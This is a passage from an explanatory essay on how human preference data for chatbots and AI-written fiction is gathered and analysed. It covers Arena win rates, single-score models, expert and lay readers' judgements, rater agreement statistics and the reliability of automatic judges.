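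Bakshi and colleagues explain this by arguing that close relatives share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Based on scores from all contests, yi-large-preview should beat yi-large 55% of the time, but it won 65% of the 229 decisive contests between them. A map drawn from win rates would place these near-copies three times as far apart as their scores would. Contests between versions of one model also ended in ties more often than contests between unrelated models (44% compared with 35%), so the effect depends partly on how an analyst treats ties. When Bakshi and colleagues modelled every tie, the multiplier for versions of one model fell to 1.21.

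Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, offer a better basis for a map. In their model, the probability that A beats B depends on the score gap divided by a measure of spread:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)) / √v))

The variance of the random part of the difference between two chatbots is v, which is small when the chatbots tend to do well and badly on the same occasions. With a score gap of 1, a v of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, while a v of 0.25 gives 88%. The statistical model therefore separates how alike two chatbots are from which is better, whereas the 2024 map used one number for both. Ameli and colleagues show that different covariances between the chatbots can fit the votes equally well, but that the dissimilarities derived from them are unique. They use these dissimilarities to draw maps and find clusters.

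### Testing the votes against a single score

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) later tested directly whether one score per model can account for arena votes. They added predictors to a Bradley–Terry model of contests between 129 chatbots. The predictors improved the fit significantly (p ≈ 0.001), so strictly speaking the single-score model is false.

Tang and colleagues compared several rating systems by how well they predicted each new vote, and Elo, which updates a single score after every contest, was still hard to beat. Its average loss was 0.6607, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.693. The loss was 0.6611 for a system that gives each model several numbers and can represent cycles, and 0.6619 for one that tracks every pair separately. Tang and colleagues generally explain results like this by saying that complex systems need more data. That is less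 convincing here, because each chatbot had about 23,000 contests on average, while the system with several numbers beat Elo in the card game Hearthstone with about 4,600 per competitor. The arena votes probably depart only slightly from what a single score can represent.

Xing measured this departure in a set of 57,477 votes. If every model has one score, the log-odds around any loop of models, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, must add up to zero. Real votes never do so exactly, so Xing tested whether the departure exceeds sampling error. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The best single scores explain part of the observed log-odds and leave a cyclic part that no scores can explain. To see how large the cyclic part would be by chance, Xing generated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted scores, much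 as McAdams and colleagues used simulation to choose the number of listener classes.

The cyclic share of the real votes was 4.2%. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them were as large as the real one. The 2024 map lacked this kind of check, which shows how much apparent structure a single scale and sampling error can produce together. The excess was small, since after a rough correction for noise, single scores lost about 0.0013 bits per vote, and a vote can carry at most one bit. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06.

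No individual loop of three models stood out, and the log-odds can fail to add up without circular preferences, so the result does not mean that voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In one of Xing's examples, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model still ranks B first because B wins more contests in total (1.28 per round, compared with 1.20 for A).

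Bakshi and colleagues, using many more votes, also tested models that allow real cycles. These models gained almost nothing on held-out votes and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots absent from their training data. A six-parameter correction based only on which chatbots are related did better than models with hundreds of parameters, although most of its gain came from predicting ties. The correction moved no chatbot more than three places on the leaderboard, mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated chatbots.

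### Opposed voters in a pooled win rate

Voters can disagree even when a single score fits their votes well, as the example of the short, medium and long summaries showed. A map of win rates can hide even sharper conflicts. If half of all voters always choose a warm chatbot over a terse one and the other half always do the opposite, each chatbot wins 50% of the time and the map puts both at the same point, even though warmth decides every vote.

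The chatbot map has points for the models but none for the people who voted on them. Its researchers had no identifying or demographic information about these people, so they could not look for groups among them or ask whether background explained the groups. Diaconis and colleagues, by contrast, could map 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005, because the record names each member and nearly everyone voted on the same questions. They defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. The first axis separated Democrats from Republicans, although the calculation did not use party labels, and each party formed its own horseshoe.

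Voter IDs alone would help only a little. Most Arena users cast only a few votes, and two users rarely judge the same answers because they write their own prompts and see different pairs of models.

Differences between voters may indirectly explain why votes between related models look more decisive, as Bakshi and colleagues found. Suppose one lab's house style adds 2 points to its models' scores for the half of voters who like it and subtracts 2 for the half who dislike it. When two of the lab's models meet, the style cancels out, and a model with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time. Against another lab's model, the same lead becomes 3 for the first half of voters and −1 for the second. The first half choose the model 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so its pooled win rate is only 61%.

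The figures would be the same if every voter agreed but the 2 points depended on the prompt, with the lab's style suiting questions about code and spoiling poems. Bakshi and colleagues tried to control for this by sorting prompts into 20 topics, and the effect remained, but broad topics cannot capture all the differences between prompts. They say they cannot separate differences between voters from the effects of similarity within a single vote.

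Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, assume that users' preferences differ and ask how a ranking should treat minorities. They adapt a condition from voting theory called local stability. For a list of the top k models, no more than a certain share of users may prefer any one omitted model to every model on the list. That share shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so a longer list must satisfy smaller groups. Using LMArena data, they show that a Bradley–Terry ranking can break this condition, while their own method gives stronger guarantees. A developer could use such a list to serve people with different tastes without knowing who they are, but would need data about the voters to explain why their tastes differ.

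## Lay and expert readers of AI-written fiction

Studies that compare AI-written fiction with human writing contradict each other. In one dataset, business students chose a small language model's film synopses over human-written ones 58% of the time. In another, literary experts chose chatbot stories over those from *The New Yorker* only 2% of the time. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that much of the contradiction arises because readers value different things in a text. They reanalysed five public datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and tried to infer each reader's priorities from the ratings.

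| Dataset | Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 68 business students | Film synopses of about 80 words | AI text preferred 57.6% of the time |
| HANNA | Crowd workers | Stories written from short prompts | Human stories scored higher on all six criteria |
| Confederacy | 10 creative writing students | Comic stories of 250–1,200 words | AI text preferred 23.0% |
| Pron vs Prompt | 6 literary scholars, editors and teachers | Imaginary film synopses of about 600 words | AI text preferred 13.1% |
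| TTCW | 10 writing professors, literary agents and trained writers | Stories of 1,000–2,400 words | AI text preferred 2.2% |

### A reader as a set of weights

The analysis rests on the vector model of preference. It describes each text by a list of measured features, such as average sentence length or how positive the mood is. A reader's score for a text is a weighted sum of those features:

U(j, i) = Σ_f w(j, f) × x(i, f)

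Here x(i, f) is the amount of feature f in text i, and w(j, f) is the weight reader j gives that feature. Unlike the weights in INDSCAL, these show what a reader likes. A weight is positive if the reader wants more of the feature and negative if the reader wants less. Together, a reader's weights form an arrow pointing in the direction in which the reader's liking grows fastest. Doubling all of them doesn't change how the reader ranks the texts.

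The analyst can use each reader's weights as coordinates in a "preference space". If the features are readability and rhetorical variety, a reader with weights of 3 and 1 is at (3, 1), and a reader with the opposite priorities is at (1, 3). Readers with similar priorities are close together even if they have never read the same text, so the analyst can in principle compare people across datasets.

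Under this model, a reader prefers text a to text b when Σ_f w(j, f) × (x(a, f) − x(b, f)) is above zero, so only the differences between the two texts matter. Marco and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They measured 17 features of every text, including readability, sentence length, range of themes, variety of rhetorical devices and several aspects of mood.
2. For each reader, they took every pair of texts that the reader had valued differently, subtracted one text's features from the other's, and recorded which text the reader preferred. They also entered each pair in reverse, so that the first text won in exactly half of the examples.
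3. They trained a separate random forest on each reader's examples. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first text's sentences are at least four words longer.
4. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the forest's decisions. These 17 importance values stand in for the reader's weights.
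5. They sorted the readers into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each reader to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its readers, and repeats until nothing changes.

One cluster consisted mainly of readers from SLM and HANNA. Marco and colleagues call them "surface-focused" because sentence structure, vocabulary and readability best predicted their choices. The other cluster, the "holistic" readers, consisted largely of the experts from Pron vs Prompt and TTCW. Their choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood. The creative writing students were divided between the two clusters. The clustering used no information about who was an expert.

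The profiles of the other four datasets list 94 of the 101 readers, which would leave seven for HANNA. Sixteen of the 101 were therefore experts, and about two-thirds came from one group of business students.

### How well the data determine the weights

Marco and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which estimates the weighted sum directly. The random forests predicted readers' choices better, with higher F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) on pairs not used in training. Marco and colleagues conclude that literary judgement probably involves thresholds and combinations of features, which a weighted sum can't represent.

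A model can predict a reader's preferences on unseen pairs without having identified the reader's priorities. Each Confederacy reader rated 13 texts, which make 78 pairs, and every text appears in 12 of them. Unless the analyst holds out whole texts, a forest can predict a new pair correctly because it has already learned from other pairs that this reader liked one text and disliked the other.

A more basic problem is that 13 texts are too few to determine weights for 17 features. Some set of weights will reproduce practically any ranking of the texts, including a random one, and many different sets will do it equally well. The same problem applies to weights for the TTCW experts, who rated about 14 stories each. The importance values for the six experts in Pron vs Prompt are better supported, because each expert rated 120 texts.

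The two clusters need similar caution because k-means divides readers into two groups even when they are spread evenly along a line, although Marco and colleagues chose the number of clusters with standard validation methods. The students' intermediate position is what we would expect if training gradually moved readers from one set of priorities towards another.

### Importance has no sign

A forest's importance values show how much a feature matters to a reader, but not whether the reader likes it. The calculation uses Gini impurity. If the first text wins in a share p of a set of examples, the impurity is

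1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This impurity is 0.5 when each side wins half the time and 0 when one side always wins. A good question sorts the examples into purer sets, and a feature's importance is its share of the total reduction in impurity.

Lena likes cheerful stories and Omar likes bleak ones, and neither cares about anything else. Both of their forests split on which story is more cheerful, but Lena's predicts that she will choose that story and Omar's predicts that he will choose the other. This split reduces the impurity from 0.5 to 0 in both forests, so mood has an importance of 1 and the other 16 features have an importance of 0. The analysis therefore puts Lena and Omar at the same point, although they disagree about every pair of stories. The vector model would have given them mood weights of 1 and −1.

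Marco and colleagues look for the direction of each preference afterwards, by checking which features were high in the texts that each group tended to favour. This works reasonably well for the experts, who nearly always favoured the human texts, but badly for the business students, who chose the AI synopses only 58% of the time. All the students may have slightly liked the AI's longer, more elaborate sentences, or a majority may have liked them and a minority disliked them. Importance values would be much the same in both cases.

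The evidence that lay readers prefer a rich vocabulary has a further problem. Marco and colleagues report an average lexical diversity in SLM of −646 for the human synopses and −239 for the AI ones, and they count the less negative figure as richer vocabulary. But they define the measure as the number of words divided by a count, which can't be negative. The figures need to be recalculated before the finding can be relied on.

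The method can also miss a preference for a moderate amount of something. A reader who likes sentences of about 20 words will prefer a text that averages 20 words per sentence to one that averages 10, and a text that averages 30 to one that averages 40. The forest uses only the differences between the preferred and rejected texts, +10 and −10, and not the averages themselves. If the texts are spread evenly on both sides of 20 words, sentence length will appear unimportant even for a reader who judges by nothing else. Logistic regression would keep the signs that the forest discards, and adding the square of each feature would allow for moderate preferences. But that would require 34 weights per reader, and most of these readers rated too few texts to estimate even 17.

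### Expertise or dataset?

The experts and the lay readers also judged different texts. The business students read 80-word synopses, which have room for roughly three sentences of about 25 words each. Even if they had a taste for thematic development or varied sentence rhythm, they could hardly have shown it in judging texts that short. The experts read texts seven to thirty times as long.

The human-written texts also differed. The experts compared chatbots with *New Yorker* writers or the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, while the human synopses in SLM came from public film databases. Pron's synopses are close to neutral in mood, averaging 0.05, while GPT-4's are clearly positive, at 0.78. Because mood separates his texts from GPT-4's, a forest trained on the choices of people who nearly always prefer Pron will rely heavily on it, even if the experts chose him for his imagery and never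 thought about mood.

The scoring differed too. TTCW's experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about creativity, whereas HANNA's crowd workers rated stories on six five-point scales, including relevance and coherence. Readers asked to rate coherence will probably pay more attention to it.

Expertise hardly varies within most of the datasets, so the sample is better thought of as a few datasets than as 101 readers. Of the five datasets, two have clearly lay readers and two have clearly expert readers. If each of these four were assigned at random to one of two clusters, there would be a one-in-eight chance of the lay datasets falling in one cluster and the expert datasets in the other. This separation is much weaker evidence than the match between diagnoses and judgements in Helm and Tucker's colour study.

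The expertise explanation still has some merit. SLM and HANNA differ in genre, rating scale, and the age and type of their AI systems, yet their readers mostly share a cluster. Pron vs Prompt and TTCW also differ considerably from each other. Expertise could link the datasets within each pair, but so could the quality of the human writing.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) tested a 15-question scheme for judging Spanish microfiction, stories of up to 300 words. Literary scholars rated the stories written by people, while a group made up mainly of reading enthusiasts rated those written by AI. A difference between the two sets of scores could therefore come from the readers or from the stories. Both kinds of reader would have to judge the same texts to separate these explanations.

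### Both groups judge the same pairs

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain.

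In a second condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This produced another 90 pairs of human and AI excerpts.

The 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 college-educated people recruited online served as lay judges. The judges were not told which excerpts came from an AI. For each pair, three experts and five lay judges chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. The majority decided each result.

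| Share of pairs in which the majority chose the human text | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to style, prompted AI | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closeness to style, fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Expert and lay judges differed by 39 percentage points in their quality preferences for prompted AI text. With fine-tuned text, both groups preferred the AI, experts in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

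This shows that readers differ by background much more convincingly than the two clusters do, and the difference is larger than the essay graders' professions would suggest. However, the experts had also written the competing excerpts. They had studied the same sample passages and struggled with the same task, which may have made them notice things that other trained readers would not. TTCW gives some reassurance, because its experts had not written the human stories they judged and still ranked them first in 89% of the sets.

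The majority rule makes the gap between expert and lay judges look larger than it was between individuals. If each expert had independently chosen the human text with a probability of 73.5%, a majority of three experts would have chosen it 82.7% of the time. For majorities of five lay judges, an individual probability of 46.8% would produce the reported 44.0%. The gap between individuals would then be 27 percentage points instead of 39. Experts' votes on the same pair were not independent, so the true gap is probably between these two figures.

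### Were the lay judges only less careful?

The lay judges agreed poorly with one another. Their kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.07 and 0.22, while the experts' kappa for judgements of quality was between 0.41 and 0.67. If judges choose each side equally often, two lay judges agreed on 54% to 61% of pairs and two experts on 71% to 84%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take this as a reason to recruit experts for such tasks.

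For the prompted pairs alone, guessing could explain the lay judges' result. Coin tosses would split 150 pairs at least as unevenly as 44% to 56% about one time in six. The abstract's claim that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing" is therefore too strong, and the paper's own results section reports that they had no clear preference in this condition.

Guesswork doesn't explain the results for the fine-tuned pairs, though. Coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 69% to 31% in 90 pairs less than one time in a thousand. Carelessness moves a group's percentages towards 50%, so if lay judges shared the experts' standards but were less careful, their percentages should lie between the experts' and 50%. They would have to be so careless on the prompted pairs that their percentage fell from the experts' 83% almost to 50%, yet about as careful as the experts on the fine-tuned pairs.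 It would be odd for lay judges to be most careless on the pairs where the experts saw the clearest difference, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

The low kappa doesn't show that lay judges' preferences are worthless, because kappa measures whether judges agree on which pairs are exceptions and can be low even when nearly everyone leans the same way. If every lay judge independently chose the fine-tuned AI text 60% of the time, the majority of five would choose it in 68% of pairs, almost exactly the reported share, and kappa would still be 0.

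It is unclear why the lay judges disagreed so much. Some may have read inattentively, and others may have wanted different things from a story. (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports large differences between individual readers on a panel of only seven.) The design didn't include repeat judgments of the same pair by the same judge, so these data can't separate the two explanations.

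### The reasons judges gave

Every judge had to justify each choice in two to five sentences and point to passages in the text. Lay judges mostly praised writing that was fluent, organised and easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without explaining why. Experts wrote longer justifications, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives, imagery and rhythm. They criticised repetition and over-explanation.

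The two groups sometimes reacted to the same quality in opposite ways. In one pair, an expert preferred the second excerpt for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", full of internet slang that suited the character. A lay judge found the same conversational style hard to follow and chose the first excerpt for its simple language. Another lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is famous for long sentences.

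These could be direction differences, but weight differences would produce the same comments. Both readers might enjoy a strong voice and want to understand the text on first reading, and differ only in which matters more when they can't have both. An excerpt with a distinctive voice that is also easy to read would help decide between these explanations. If the lay judge still preferred the plainer text, they would be objecting to the voice itself.

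People's stated reasons are only a rough guide to what they judged by. A lay reader who responds to the narrator's voice may call it "flow" for lack of a better word, and experts may judge by simpler criteria than they claim. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them that they had preferred AI texts. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more original one. But this finding about her taste was unwelcome, which gave her a motive to disown her earlier criteria.

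*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Porter and Machery in which non-expert readers rated GPT-3.5's poems above those of canonical poets on several qualities, including rhythm and beauty. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues object that 90.4% of those readers seldom read poetry, so their ratings may reward "superficial readability over poetic complexity". This is a fair objection to the claim that the AI's poems are better literature. The ratings still matter if the question is what the general public will enjoy, and as Chakrabarty and Dhillon point out, expert writers are not typical customers.

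### Why the gap depends on the texts

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the disagreement about quality, even though it changed the texts and not the judges. The vector model shows how this can happen. In an invented example, texts differ in ease of reading and strength of voice. Experts weight ease at 1 and voice at 3, and lay readers do the reverse. The table shows the human text's lead over the AI text on each quality and each group's resulting preference.

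| AI text | Ease | Voice | Expert's score difference | Lay reader's score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | −1 | +2 | −1 + 6 = +5 (human) | −3 + 2 = −1 (AI) |
| Fine-tuned | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 (AI) | −3 − 1 = −4 (AI) |

The prompted AI text is easier to read but has a weaker voice, so the choice depends on which quality a reader values more. The fine-tuned text is ahead on both, so everyone prefers it. The experts and lay readers have kept exactly the same weights and would disagree again as soon as the two qualities conflicted. In general, the gap between two readers' score differences for a pair of texts is

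Σ_f (w(1, f) − w(2, f)) × (x(a, f) − x(b, f))

This can be zero even when the readers' weights are far apart, as in the second row. Agreement on the fine-tuned pairs is therefore weak evidence that experts and lay readers value the same things.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that had put experts off. The experts may also have guessed that the prompted texts were AI writing, even though authorship was hidden, and marked them down for that reason. Marco and colleagues note that the experts in Pron vs Prompt became better at recognising GPT-4's texts as they read more of them. A researcher could test whether recognition affects experts' judgments by asking them to guess who wrote each excerpt. If they still preferred the human text when they guessed wrongly, their preference would be based on the writing itself.

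The two conditions are not perfectly matched, because the prompted pairs cover 50 authors and three chatbots, while the fine-tuned pairs cover only the 30 living authors and GPT-4o. The fairest comparison would use GPT-4o's prompted excerpts for the same 30 authors. The mismatch may explain some of the 45-point drop in the experts' preference for human text, but the drop is probably too large for it to explain all of it.

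The size of the gap between expert and lay readers depends on the texts they judge. *The AI Fiction Paradox* reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access it, what prompts they give it and how they organise the work. A developer who compares expert and lay annotators on the output of one polished model may find no difference, pool their labels, and then see a difference emerge after changing the prompt. To detect it in advance, the developer needs pairs of texts in which one is easier to read and the other has the stronger voice.

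## Seven readers who barely agreed

The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had similar training, unlike a mix of expert and lay readers, but they still disagreed. All were undergraduates from the English and psychology departments of one university, and the researchers picked them from 70 applicants.

Each reader judged the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories, each story about 500 words long. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the other 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The readers did not know which model wrote which story. They chose which story had more authenticity, empathy, engagement, power to provoke emotion and narrative complexity, then which they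 preferred overall, and could not declare a tie.

Reasoning models won 55.2% of the 420 overall votes, but one reader chose them in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%. The researchers argue that the readers weighted the five qualities differently and were neither careless nor confused.

### What an alpha of 0.070 means

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

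α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For a choice between two stories, the observed disagreement Dₒ is how often two readers of the same pair choose differently. The expected disagreement Dₑ is how often two votes drawn at random from the whole table would differ. Alpha is 1 when readers always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On overall preference, two readers disagreed 48.1% of the time and chance would give 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.481 / 0.5 = 0.038.

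| Question | Two readers agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.186 |
| Emotion provocation | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 |

The mean is 0.070. If the seven readers had answered by tossing coins, alpha on a single question would typically have differed from 0 by about 0.03. So the readers clearly shared some sense of which story was more empathetic, but by this measure their overall preferences are hard to distinguish from coin tosses.

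The five qualities come from *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which reported an alpha of 0.72 when five students rated 97 stories. The newer study attributes its much lower alpha of 0.070 to its stories being closer in quality. The earlier set mixed Reddit users' stories with the output of much weaker models. But the newer study also reanalysed the 2024 ratings and found a reliability of only 0.24 for a single rater and 0.60 for the average of five. The 0.24 is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.72, because both should describe how well individual raters agree.

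The comparable single-reader figure for the 60 pairs is 0.08. Part of the drop comes from the change of task, since a forced choice doesn't record how far apart two stories are. If ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.24, forced choices based on them would correlate at about 0.15. After accounting for the change of task, agreement therefore probably fell by about half, from 0.15 to 0.08.

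### The case for different weights

To find out what each reader valued, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to that reader's 60 overall choices:

P(reader prefers the story overall) = σ(β₀ + Σₘ βₘ xₘ)

Here xₘ records the reader's choice on quality m, βₘ is the weight of that quality, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. Suppose xₘ is 1 if story A wins on a quality and −1 if story B does. If A is more engaging and B more empathetic, a reader with weights of 1.5 for engagement and 0.5 for empathy has a weighted total of 1 and chooses A 73% of the time. A reader with these weights swapped chooses A 27% of the time, although both readers agree on which story wins on each quality.

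The researchers then grouped readers with similar weights. Readers 1 and 3 relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while readers 4 and 7 had fairly high weights on several qualities. As a second measure, the researchers used kappa to compare each reader's overall choices with that reader's choices on each quality. For six of the seven, the best-matching quality had a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which the researchers say random answers would not produce. Grouping the readers by these kappas gave the same innermost clusters. This only weakly confirms the clusters, because both groupings use the same answers. The researchers call the clusters exploratory.

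A larger problem is that different weights cannot explain most of the disagreement. If readers differed only in their weights, they would agree on which story was more authentic or more complex and disagree only on the overall winner. But they agreed about authenticity and complexity hardly more often than about the winner. Readers 4 and 7 are supposed to have similar weights, but in the 20 pairs where GPT-5 used high reasoning effort, reader 4 preferred its story 30% of the time and reader 7 90% of the time.

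The readers' comments also suggest that they saw the stories differently. One called a story "very nonsensical" and another called the same story "very cute". Some comments fit the researchers' account, with one reader valuing clarity and another emotional force. However, readers left only 112 comments on 420 readings.

### One impression behind six answers

All six questions appeared on one screen. A reader who liked story A may have ticked A for empathy and engagement without considering either separately, which psychologists call the halo effect. One reader wrote that a story "took an interesting route, which made it better in all categories". A reader may also have looked over their five other answers and picked the overall winner to match. In both cases, the answers about qualities will predict the overall choice even if the qualities had no part in forming it.

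The halo effect weakens the argument from kappa. Someone who tossed a coin for the overall winner and then filled in the other answers to match would also get high kappas. High kappas show that a reader's answers on one screen are consistent with each other, but not that the reader would give the same answers again.

The effect can also produce differences in weights. Suppose a reader has no priorities. They form a single impression of each pair, and their answer to each of the five questions matches it 80% of the time. The five true weights are equal, but a regression on 60 pairs would typically make the largest estimated weight more than twice the smallest. Seven such readers would get seven different profiles by chance. With real answers, the estimates are even less stable when one quality nearly duplicates the overall choice. A kappa of 0.83 means the two differ in only about five of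 60 pairs, which leaves little evidence about the other four qualities.

The halo effect was not total, though. In three pairs, all seven readers preferred the same story overall, but only three readers found it more complex. In another pair, all seven found GPT-4o's story more empathetic, but five found GPT-5's more engaging.

The researchers cite the three pairs with unanimous verdicts on overall preference as evidence that the readers could agree when the difference in quality was clear. This is weak evidence, because alpha for overall preference is within the range of chance. Seven coin tosses come out the same way one time in 64, so chance alone would produce about 0.94 unanimous verdicts in 60 pairs on average, and three or more about 7% of the time. The evidence is stronger for empathy, where alpha is clearly above zero and all seven readers agreed on at least three pairs.

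### Do readers resemble themselves?

The study lacks a direct test of whether each reader's weights are stable. Because the researchers released the individual choices, anyone could run one:

1. Divide the 20 story premises at random into two sets of ten. Each premise has three pairs, so each half contains 30 pairs and no premise appears in both.
2. Estimate each reader's five weights separately in each half. Thirty pairs are few for five weights, so the analyst should pull the estimates towards the average reader's.
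3. Subtract the average reader's weights, so that priorities common to everyone don't count as a resemblance.
4. Correlate each reader's weights in the first half with the same reader's weights in the second half, and with those of the other six readers.
5. Shuffle the readers' names in the second half and repeat step 4. If readers really differ, few of the 5,040 possible arrangements will show as large a gap between self-resemblance and resemblance to others as the true one.

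The analyst should also average the result over many random splits. If readers resemble themselves no more than they resemble each other, either they share the same weights or the data are too noisy to show their differences. If readers clearly resemble themselves more, that would support the researchers' account, but it would not rule out the halo effect, since one reader's general impression might always affect their judgements of engagement and another's their judgements of empathy. To rule that out, a researcher could ask for overall preferences on one day and judgements of the separate qualities on another.

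The published percentages are enough for a simpler version of the test. Readers compared stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o in two sets of 20 pairs, the first with automatic reasoning effort and the second with high. Every story was new. The table shows how often each reader chose GPT-5's story in each set.

| Reader | Overall preference | Authenticity | Narrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 45%, 50% |
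| 2 | 55%, 60% | 65%, 65% | 40%, 25% |
| 3 | 55%, 60% | 60%, 75% | 35%, 50% |
| 4 | 50%, 30% | 35%, 15% | 75%, 75% |
| 5 | 60%, 80% | 40%, 35% | 65%, 40% |
| 6 | 80%, 75% | 75%, 65% | 40%, 45% |
| 7 | 90%, 90% | 85%, 80% | 85%, 85% |

Across the seven readers, the two sets correlate at 0.79 for overall preference, and between 0.75 and 0.93 on all six questions. The sample is small and the six questions are not independent, but random answers would be unlikely to produce such consistently high correlations. The readers evidently had stable reactions to GPT-5's writing that differed from one reader to another.

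These reactions are better evidence of real divergence than the regressions, and they suggest a different explanation. In both sets, reader 2 usually found GPT-5's stories more authentic and less complex than GPT-4o's, and reader 4 found the reverse. They may have meant different things by "authentic" and "complex", or they may have responded to different features of the prose. For example, GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter, and the seven readers together tended to favour the story with shorter sentences. An analyst could check whether some readers wanted the opposite by relating each reader's choices to sentence length and other measured features, as in the vector model. Measured features are also unaffected by any halo effect.

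Reader 6 took a median of 108 seconds per pair, a pace of almost 600 words a minute even if answering took no time. The researchers kept this reader's answers, partly because reader 6 was a professional reader and partly because removing them changed the overall results by less than 2 percentage points. The second reason is weak, since removing someone who answered at random would move an average of 55% by only about 1 point. But the table shows that reader 6 chose GPT-5's story in 80% of one set and 75% of the other, which would be unlikely if the answers were random.

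The readers had much the same background, so that doesn't explain their disagreement. Differences in age, class or reading habits might, but seven people are too few to test that.

### An automatic judge that nearly always agreed with itself

The researchers also had language models score each story from 1 to 5 on the five qualities, and counted the story with the higher average as the winner. By this method, the reasoning model's story won 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), compared with 55.2% of human votes.

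The two percentages measure different things, because one is a share of pairs and the other is a share of votes. If every reader had a 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that could detect this slight advantage without error would choose that story every time. The DeepSeek pairs are more convincing evidence of bias. The readers leaned slightly against R1, giving it 42.9% of their votes, while the judge chose it in 19 of 20 pairs, including one in which all seven readers preferred V3.

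The researchers had chosen the judge's components by how well they matched averaged human ratings from the 2024 study, so the judge had no way to represent disagreement among readers. A developer who replaced the seven readers with this judge would get consistent labels but lose all the differences between readers 1 and 7.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Readers who had to choose in every pair may sometimes have had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things an annotator's answer can reflect. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from a misread question or a misused scale, and a genuine preference is an attitude the person would express again.

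They classified 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which an annotator had given the exact same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to artifacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the shares don't describe annotations in general. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could reasonably have a preference about the content.

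Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same annotator's ratings of requests with equivalent meanings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Unstable answers can look like real divergence. Two readers with no preference will disagree on half of all pairs, and so will two readers with strong but unrelated tastes. Preferences that readers construct while answering are harder to recognise, because a reader who has just noticed a vivid character may give six consistent answers and a different six next week. The study of seven readers never repeated a pair, so individual choices may have been unstable in this way, but such instability would not easily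 explain leanings that recur over 40 pairs.

Instability can also hide divergence. If two readers have exactly opposite tastes but each chooses against their own taste 30% of the time, they will agree on 42% of pairs. With 60 pairs, an analyst could easily mistake that for the 50% expected by chance.

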